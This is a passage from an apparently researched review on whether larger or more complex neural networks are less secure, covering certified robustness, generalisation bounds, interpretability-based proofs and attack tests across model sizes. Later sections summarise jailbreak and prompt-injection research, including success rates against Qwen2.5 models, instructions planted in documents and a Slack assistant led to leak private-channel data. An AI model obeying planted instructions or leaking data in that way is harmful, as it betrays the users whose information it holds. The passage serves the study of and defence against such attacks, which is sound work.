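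The improvement since 2019 cannot be attributed to size alone. The 2022 classifier was also trained on a larger set of images than ImageNet, and the classifier in the last row did better with less than a third as many parameters as the 2022 one. Lei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training networks of three sizes in the same way, and found that the larger ones had higher certified accuracy. At radius 1, it rose from 45.6% for the middle size to 51.2% for the largest, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (76.8% and 77.4%). The extra size therefore made correct answers more robust, which widening LipNeXt had not done. This is evidence against the flaw claim, although it comes from one method and 500 test images.

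In the same experiments, certifying an image took 53 seconds with the middle-sized network and 101 seconds with the largest, using the same number of samples. Cutting the samples for the middle-sized network from 100,000 to 10,000 reduced the time to 6 seconds and lowered certified accuracy at radius 1 by only 0.4 percentage points.

A single noise level cannot suit every radius. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the limit of 3.2σ rules out any radius above 1.6. Doubling σ raises the limit but hides more of the image, and in the 2022 experiments it cut ordinary accuracy from 77.1% to 60.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method uses a second smoothed network to make it and certifies that network too. Each network gets half of the permitted error rate, and the final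 radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

On CIFAR-10, this increased the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds and, at most radii, improved on earlier methods that vary the noise. The benefit on ImageNet was less clear. At radius 1 the method certified 48.0% of images, less than the 52.4% that Sun and colleagues measured for ordinary smoothing with σ fixed at 0.5. At radius 2 it certified 17.0%, while the fixed noise level could certify none. Sun and colleagues also translated their proofs into Lean, a proof-checking language, so a machine has checked the mathematics behind the certificates.

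### What the guarantee covers

At the usual error rate of 0.1%, sampling produces a false certificate at most once in a thousand attempts, on average, so someone who certifies 50,000 images should expect up to 50 false certificates. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the error rate to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The error comes from unlucky noise during certification. A valid certificate covers every change within the radius, including those an attacker would choose.

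More seriously, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier can be as fragile as before, so the operator has to deploy the voting system and run the base classifier several times on every input. Choosing a label takes fewer votes than certifying a radius. With 100 samples, the system Cohen and colleagues tested took 0.15 seconds per photograph but gave no answer on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it gave no answer on 1%.

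An attacker may be able to leave the right label with barely more than half the votes by making a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. A deployed system with a limited number of samples will then often give no answer. The certificate guarantees that the ideal vote would not choose a different label, but it does not guarantee that the system will answer.

### Other norms and larger images

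The L2 radius guarantees little against attacks that change every pixel slightly, because for an input of *d* numbers, an L2 radius of *R* implies an L∞ radius of only *R*/√*d*. For *R* = 1.16, the L∞ radius is about five brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

To certify such a photograph at an L∞ radius of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, smoothing would need an L2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Three papers in 2020, by Greg Yang, Aounon Kumar and Avrim Blum, each with colleagues, showed that other kinds of noise do not remove this dependence on dimension when the certificate relies only on the votes.

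Higher resolution is less of a problem than the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger versions of an image remain recognisable under stronger noise. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding more of the content. The L2 radius then doubles along with √*d*, so the L∞ radius stays the same. This works only if the additional pixels mostly repeat their neighbours. As with exact verification, input dimension therefore causes more difficulty than parameter count.

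### Text and language models

Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to language models whose internals are secret. *CluCERT* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer smoothing to other certification methods, but notes that its use for text is still limited compared with its use for images.

Seferis and colleagues applied this method to models that read a picture and a written request. They add noise to the picture, leave the request unchanged and use a second language model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the picture can reverse that majority. They also prove that the guarantee remains valid as long as the second model's error rate is below one half.

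That proof assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that it calls 40% of harmful answers harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. A model that gives harmless answers only 30% of the time would then receive 58% harmless votes and could wrongly receive a certificate.

Protecting the written request requires another kind of noise, because a number such as 0.01 can't be added to a word. Researchers delete, hide or replace random tokens (words or pieces of words), and the radius becomes the number of tokens an attacker may change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps the tokens that give a prompt its structure and a random selection of the rest. A changed token can affect a vote only if the selection includes it.

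Suppose a prompt has 100 such tokens and each vote uses 10 of them. If an attacker changes six, 52% of the selections contain none of the changed tokens, so a vote that was unanimous before the attack keeps its majority. With seven changes, the share falls to 47% and the guarantee is lost. Selecting only five tokens per vote would allow 12 changes, but the model would have to judge the request from those five. Selecting 50 would make the model's task much easier but allow no changes.

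In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified safety detectors, which decide whether a request is harmful. They added noise by replacing random tokens with others. For a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens per request. In an easier setting, where the attacker can change only tokens in a region at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41 for a detector based on the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The settings differ too much for these figures to show how model size affects the certificates.

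Certificates this small rule out few realistic attacks, since attackers who write their own prompts can choose every token. Better methods could extend the certificates, but there is a limit, because added tokens can change what the correct answer is. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, and a detector that still flagged the request would be wrong.

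## Guarantees about average performance

A certificate of local robustness covers every change to an input within a given radius. A weaker guarantee puts an upper bound on how often a network fails, or how badly it does on average, when its inputs come from a fixed source, such as ordinary web pages.

Testing provides such guarantees with little work. If a network gets 2% of 10,000 fresh random examples wrong, its true error rate is below about 3.5% with 99% confidence, however many parameters it has. As with randomised smoothing, the work grows only in proportion to the computation needed to run the network, so the cost claim fails here too. Rare failures take more testing, and showing with the same confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million takes about 4.6 million fresh examples with no failures.

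Researchers have also looked for guarantees that need no fresh examples, partly to explain why large networks work on new data. These guarantees depend on the training data or the weights, and complexity matters again here.

### Short descriptions and new data

A network's score on its training examples is weak evidence by itself, because training selected the network for that score. A large enough network could memorise the answers. How misleading the score can be depends on how many networks training could have selected.

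Suppose that, before seeing any data, somebody fixes a code that describes networks as strings of bits. At most 2^*C* networks have a description of *C* bits. Take one of them and test it on *m* random examples. The probability that its error rate comes out lower than the true rate by ε or more is at most *e*^(−2*m*ε²). The probability that this happens to any of the 2^*C* networks is at most 2^*C* times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

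true error ≤ training error + √((*C* · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*)).

With a million examples, δ = 0.01 and a description of 10,000 bits, the true error rate is at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error. A description of a million bits raises this limit to 59 points. A network with 100 million parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits each, takes 1.6 billion bits. The formula then gives a limit above 2,000%, which researchers call vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

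The formula contains the length of the description but not the number of parameters, and the two can differ enormously. Before training, a network's weights usually come from a random-number generator, so the network's design and the generator's starting number are enough to describe them all, even if there are billions. A trained network's description only has to add the changes that training made.

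### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for language models. The paper scores a model by its average number of bits per token, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens scores 15.62 bits, so a useful bound has to be lower than that.

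They used the design of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Training adjusted only a much smaller set of numbers, which determined the changes to the weights, much as in the image classifier Pope mentioned. The resulting compressed model had a guarantee of 12.12 bits per token. It scored 10.53 on new documents, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 1,500. A model of the same design, trained in the usual way, scored 4.35, or about one in 20, but its guarantee was much weaker, at 70.76 bits. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

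Lotfi and colleagues also found that larger models had better bounds. The evidence is thin, because the bounds for five models of 124 to 849 million parameters all lay between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the largest model did not have the best one. They had tuned the larger models less, so more tuning might have improved those models' bounds. Still, a nearly sevenfold increase in parameters did not worsen the guarantee. Computing a bound took 45 minutes on one graphics processor, because a sample of 10,000 documents was enough.

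These bounds treat each document as one example, and large models have far more parameters than training documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts every token as an example, which gives a much larger *m*. But the guarantee is narrower, because it keeps the training texts fixed and only limits the model's average loss if each next token in them were drawn again.

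Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved this approach and applied it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient use of computation. They rounded every weight to four bits, so the description takes 4/20, or 0.2, bits per training token at every size. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed on it.

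They illustrate the bound with a typical model at three bits per weight. They measure loss in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

| What the bound adds to the training loss | Nats per token | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 1.22 | constant |
| Protection against extreme losses on single tokens | 0.47 | constant |
| Loss caused by rounding the weights | 0.10 | falls |
| Variation in loss between tokens | 0.03 | falls |

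The total is about 1.8 nats, so if the training loss is 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of one in 45, while the model gives it about one in 7 on its training text.

Larger models do provably generalise better under these bounds, as the title claims, but only the smaller parts of the gap between the training loss and the guaranteed loss shrink. At the four bits used in the experiments, the two constant parts add up to about 2.0 nats for every model. Variation between tokens mattered more than in the example. The curve fitted by Finzi and colleagues implies that it added about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters and 0.12 at 7 billion. Most of the gap therefore stays the same as models grow, and the guaranteed loss falls largely because the training loss does.

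Finzi and colleagues also argue that the model's description should become shorter relative to the data. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models and train them in step on the same text. The sender encodes each token using the model's current predictions, and the code gets shorter as the model improves. The total length of the message, minus the length of the same text encoded with the finished model, estimates how much information went into the model. For Pythia, this estimate was roughly 600,000 · √*N* bits for *N* parameters.

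At a billion parameters the estimate is 19 billion bits, which is worse than the 4 billion from storing each weight in four bits. At a trillion parameters the estimate would be 600 billion bits, compared with 4 trillion for four-bit storage. The two methods break even between 20 and 30 billion parameters, which is larger than any model in the experiment, so the advantage for very large models is an extrapolation. If it holds, the largest models will have the strongest guarantees of this kind, contrary to what their parameter counts suggest.

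Another way to shorten the description is to count a model's features, the patterns that a separate program finds in the model's internal activity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 small at 14.84 bits, barely better than the 15.62 for guessing. For Gemma-2B, a much larger model, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds are about 7 bits above the measured loss. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, only the bound for Gemma was still better than guessing.

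### Proofs built from an explanation

None of these bounds requires knowing how the network produces its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge reduces the computation needed to prove how accurate a network is, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what procedure it has learned.

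Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. The transformers differed only in their random starting points. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs, and they all worked in much the same way. Each transformer gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

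There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a brute-force proof can run the network on each. A second proof uses the network's structure to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. It is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The paper also tests 100 shorter, "sub-cubic" strategies, which rely on more of the explanation of how the network works.

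| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Its advantage would grow with longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences, far too many to check, but the cubic proof would take only about six times as much work. As with software, the work a proof takes depends heavily on how much structure somebody can find and use.

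Among the sub-cubic proofs, the bound also tended to be tighter for transformers that fitted the simple explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

### How small errors spoil a proof

The shortest proofs fail because the explanation is never quite complete. A transformer computes its attention by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so ignoring the other patterns causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices takes work that a short proof has to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore tried simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the leftover parts combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was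 orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on performance worthless.

The reason is easier to see in a sum of a thousand leftover errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, but in the worst case it is 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it contains a reason to rule that out, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

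Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out the rule for a network of many layers. If a layer can amplify a change by at most a factor *K*, then

error after the layer ≤ *K* · (error before it) + (new error from that layer).

If *K* = 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the total error after ten layers is at most about 10. If *K* = 1, as in networks built from orthogonal layers, it is at most 0.1.

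The same paper tries to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It derives the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. On a language model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer of a certain type, but vacuous for the whole model. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Wu and others on networks trained to do a kind of abstract arithmetic, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

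Gross and colleagues suggested estimating what the leftovers typically do instead of reasoning about the worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pursued this at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method calculates averages, correlations and similar statistics for each layer's activity from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which take the most computation to test. In theory the advantage also grows with width, but the method works less well on deeper networks. It produces estimates rather than proofs, and the results concern untrained networks, whose randomness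 makes typical behaviour easier to predict.

### Networks trained to have short explanations

Schneier held that the only way to evaluate security is to analyse the system, so it would help if designers could make networks easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

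They gave each network 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of the network's parts (a circuit) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. In one task, the network had to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine edges. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and the network then copies that information to the end of the text. They worked through three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each.

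Circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of parameters fixed made the circuits smaller but the network less capable. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the network more capable. The larger network was therefore easier to explain, the opposite of what the maxim predicts if complexity means parameter count.

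Description length fits these results better. Describing a sparse network requires listing the positions of its nonzero weights, and each position takes about log₂ *N* bits in a network of *N* parameters. Going from one billion parameters to ten billion raises this from about 30 bits to 33, so the list grows by only about a tenth if the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, largely because graphics processors work best on solid blocks of numbers. For networks with few enough nonzero weights to stay interpretable, the explanations have become more detailed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse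 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense networks.

Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that very capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. That would limit this kind of assurance, but their experiments do not show where the limit would be. The circuits are also not proofs, because freezing the other parts at their averages is a weaker check than the one the researchers would prefer.

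### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An average guarantee protects against an attacker only to the extent that the attacker's inputs resemble ordinary ones. Suppose a network fails on one ordinary input in a million. If an attacker can make any input at most 1,000 times as common as usual, the network still fails on at most one input in a thousand. But an attacker who can send anything can send a failing input every time. In Yudkowsky's calculation, only one in 10²³⁰⁰ possible inputs makes the system misbehave, so its average performance is almost perfect.

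The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers are right on 99.92% of inputs, which leaves about 13,000 inputs on which each one fails. The cubic proof guarantees only that this number is below 800,000. An attacker can look for the failing inputs, so a guarantee about average accuracy rules out every attack only if it reaches 100%. Randomised smoothing also starts from an average, but it avoids this problem because the defender adds random noise after the attacker has chosen the input.

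An explanation can reveal failures that a good average hides. In another of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the network had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the network close a simple list with two brackets. They also predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, so that the network would close a nested list with only one bracket. This attack worked too, even on dense networks of similar ability.

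Explanations can also fail under attack. For dense language models, researchers often train a simpler replacement network to imitate part of the model, then use its active features to explain what the model is doing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, with one type of replacement network, only about eight or nine stayed the same. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two did. In one example, features that had indicated growing a pathogen now indicated workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Some of this instability comes from the original model, whose next-token prediction changed after 21% of the single-word replacements.

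Verifiers can replace such spot checks with guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses them to find circuits that provably agree with the full network on every input in a continuous region. Ladner and Althoff computed limits on how far a replacement network can differ from GPT-2 under changes in wording, and found larger differences in later layers. Taking these limits into account when training the replacement network reduced them by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features provably stayed the same. Ladner and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately because the verifiers could not yet handle the whole model.

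## Attack tests across model sizes

Guarantees cover only certain kinds of input change, or only average inputs. Most of what people know about how well networks resist attackers comes from attacking them and counting how often the attack works. These tests can't show whether an untried attack would work, but they can be run on networks of any size, so they are the most direct check of the claim that complexity brings flaws. If that claim is true, the same attack effort should succeed more often against a larger network.

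### Image classifiers

How a network is trained affects its resistance to attack far more than its size does. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none once an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. All the networks near the top of the leaderboard went through adversarial training.

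Among adversarially trained networks, larger ones resist attacks better. One method from 2021 appears on the list at three sizes, each trained partly on 100 million computer-generated images. The parameter counts are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% | 67% |
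| 37 million | 87.5% | 63.4% | 72% |
| 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% | 74% |

Widening LipNeXt had raised certified accuracy almost entirely by making more answers correct. Here the extra size mostly made correct answers harder to overturn.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how far this could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. For *N* parameters and *D* images of ideal quality, they fitted the loss with

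*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* stays constant. Converted into accuracy under attack, the fit levels off near 90%, however much computation is used. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The paper's own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71%.

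They also found that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the computation they used. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation as the previous best network of 267 million, did 0.9 percentage points better because it was trained on more images.

To explain the plateau, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. They and GPT-4 often could not name the original object either, and the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or the image clearly showed something else. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average score would be about 90%, close to the plateau. The study is small, and the attack targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. But it does expose a fault in the specification,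 because local robustness at this radius requires the label "horse" even for an altered picture that no longer looks like a horse. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score only to 79.5%, so most of its failures were real.

That network still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench and found none for CIFAR-10 from after 2024. This may reflect fading interest as much as a lack of progress, because a better result exists outside the list. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a transformer (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Moving to a larger transformer added 0.9 points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2.

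On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%. Scale has helped more on ImageNet. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a network of about a billion parameters, trained on some five billion examples, that keeps 71% accuracy at radius 4/255, over ten points more than earlier work. Robust models are still less accurate on unattacked images. Bunzel's were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet than ordinarily trained networks of the same design.

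*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) links a tenfold increase in parameters to a 13.4% fall in the attack success rate across 36 vision models, and a tenfold increase in training data to a fall of only 3.2%. Most of its "attacks" are random noise, masks, corrupted images and changes of style, none of which involves a search for the network's weak points. The result supports Pope's observation that large networks tolerate disturbances, but it doesn't show that they can resist an opponent.

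### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested ten Pythia models, which had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The classifiers did simple tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was favourable. The attacks searched for a short string of text that changed the model's answer when added to the input. Only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack were counted, so its ordinary errors did not count as successful attacks.

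Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed, except in a test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, where larger models resisted the attack better. The chat models had already had safety training, which may explain the difference.

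Adversarial training helped at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation overall, because each round required more. Any initial advantage they had over smaller models persisted but did not grow.

Larger models had an advantage when the attack changed. After training against attack strings at the end of the input, they also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, while small models learned this slowly or not at all. No model of any size learned to resist strings placed at the beginning.

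Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate against a model of fixed size as the defender trains it for longer. When the defender doubled the training compute, the attacker could maintain that rate with less than double the attack compute. If attack compute grew with the square root of training compute, for instance, a hundredfold increase in training would require only a tenfold increase in attack compute. With larger models, this relationship shifted in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacks would eventually need more compute than defence. This is an extrapolation from one kind of defence on classifiers. It also compares training, which the defender does once, with an attack that must be repeated for each new input.

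Larger models take more computation to attack partly because they take more computation to run. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation needed to get chat models to comply with half of a set of 200 harmful requests. With a search guided by the model's gradients, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computation to break as the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But it has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and the number of steps rose far less than 20-fold. The share of requests that succeeded within ten steps is a clearer measure of the effect of size.

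| Qwen2.5 model | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The larger models were clearly better at resisting the most laborious attack, but size made almost no difference against the two that took less work, which a sensible attacker would try first.

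Changing the training while holding size fixed had larger effects. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, released a version from each stage of training. Ready-made disguises worked on every request before any safety training and on 50% after the first stage, but on 67% after the second and 90% after the last. In another pair of models, extra safety training cut the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient-guided search from 36% to 67%.

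There is also evidence that scale can make models easier to attack. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others in which models trained with more computation did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

A successful jailbreak is also more dangerous when the model is more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected several Claude models' performance on five standard tests of ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The study compares models by ability rather than parameter count, and it does not establish that the stronger model was easier to jailbreak. But two models with the same rate of successful attacks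 can carry very different risks.

### More computation at the same size

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so an operator can increase the computation per answer without changing the weights. Zaremba and colleagues tested how this affects attacks on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. When the rule was unambiguous, such as an instruction to ignore a marked passage while solving a sum, longer reasoning often reduced the attack's success rate towards zero. It did not do so for requests where the policy was open to interpretation and the attacker could look for a wording that did not clearly break the rules.

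*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 12 open models when the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 tokens to 16,000. The rate at which one 32-billion-parameter model ignored instructions planted in a document rose from about 35% to about 75%. Resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

The benefit depended on keeping the reasoning hidden. If each token has a small chance *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a chain of *L* tokens does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted any reasoning that contained the planted instruction as a failure, one model's resistance fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This standard is harsh because it ignores whether the final answer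 was safe, but it is the right one when the reasoning contains a secret and the attacker can read it.

Other results conflict even for hidden reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through long texts. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe responses from 27% to 80% across text lengths. By contrast, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% for safety with its thinking mode on and 75.6% with it off, perhaps because a longer chain of reasoning gives an attacker's framing more chances to influence the model.

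*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked input resembles its training data, which would partly explain why the same intervention helps one model and does nothing for another. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still calls the effect of longer thinking unclear.

### Why a passed attack test is weak evidence

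An attack's success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can do. For an image classifier at a given radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

For one network listed on RobustBench, robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The network's designers proved that it is right and robust on at least 32.24% of the test images, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. For the top-ranked network, RobustBench gives only an upper bound of 73.71%, which a better attack could lower.

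Better attacks have often lowered a defence's robustness score. One defence modified the leading network and raised its score under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the modification brought the score down to 73.10%, slightly worse than the unmodified original. Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack alone, still calls the modified network the most robust. Another defence on the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack.

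In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives a more drastic example, from a defence published at a leading security conference. Its accuracy was 92% on ordinary images and appeared to rise to 100% under the designers' own attack. An attack should lower accuracy, so the rise was a sign that the attack was faulty. Carlini changed one character in the attack code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

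Carlini finds this record worrying because image classifiers are unusually easy to test. Anyone who can train a network can attack it by much the same procedure, following a gradient, which nobody can do to find all the bugs in a compiled program. Even so, researchers wrote some 9,000 papers in ten years and made little progress. Carlini can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he thinks nobody knows how to do that for a language model. There is no formula for "never explains how to build a bomb", and words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. He accepts that text might be easier to defend, but says it would be harder to know whether a defence had worked.

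Later evidence supports him. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nasr and others tested 12 recent defences for language models, most of which were reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This weakness also affects comparisons between sizes. If a large model resists an attack better than a small one, it may have fewer flaws, or the attack may suit small models better. In the Qwen2.5 results, someone who ran only the gradient-guided search would have concluded that size adds a good deal of safety, while someone who ran only the rewriting attack would have concluded that it adds almost none.

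### Size and added functions

Larger language models usually come with other changes, such as longer inputs, vision, web access and tools. These enlarge the attack surface even if the network's weights stay the same.

Longer inputs give an attacker more strings to choose from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who can add ten tokens has about 10⁴⁷ options, and one who can add a thousand has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰. Howe and colleagues point to an attack that fills a long input with examples of bad behaviour and works better with more examples. They note that nobody had yet determined whether the number of examples was responsible or whether models built for long inputs are easier to attack in general.

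Vision adds continuous inputs, on which gradient-based attacks work best. Zaremba and colleagues cite a flaw in Slack's AI assistant as an example of an attack through text that other people write. Instructions posted in a public channel could make the assistant leak data from private ones. The attacker didn't need access to the private channels because the assistant had it. Memory would prolong such an attack, since text planted in one session could still be there in the next.

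Tools also undo some of the protection that hidden reasoning provides. Wu and colleagues showed that if a model can call a tool while reasoning, a planted instruction can cause harm before the model writes an answer, even if that answer is safe.

At equal attack effort, larger networks are usually at least as hard to break as smaller ones, with exceptions such as the spam filters. In software, by contrast, complexity correlated weakly with known vulnerabilities. The evidence for networks is better in one respect, because an experimenter can attack every model equally hard, whereas records of software repairs depend on where people happened to look.

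Change history predicts flaws in software better than size does, and training is likewise a better predictor than size in neural networks. Exposure also matters in both fields, so a count of security incidents across AI products would probably mislead. The largest models tend to have the most tools and users, so they would have the most incidents even if their size contributed nothing.

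## From certificate to deployed system

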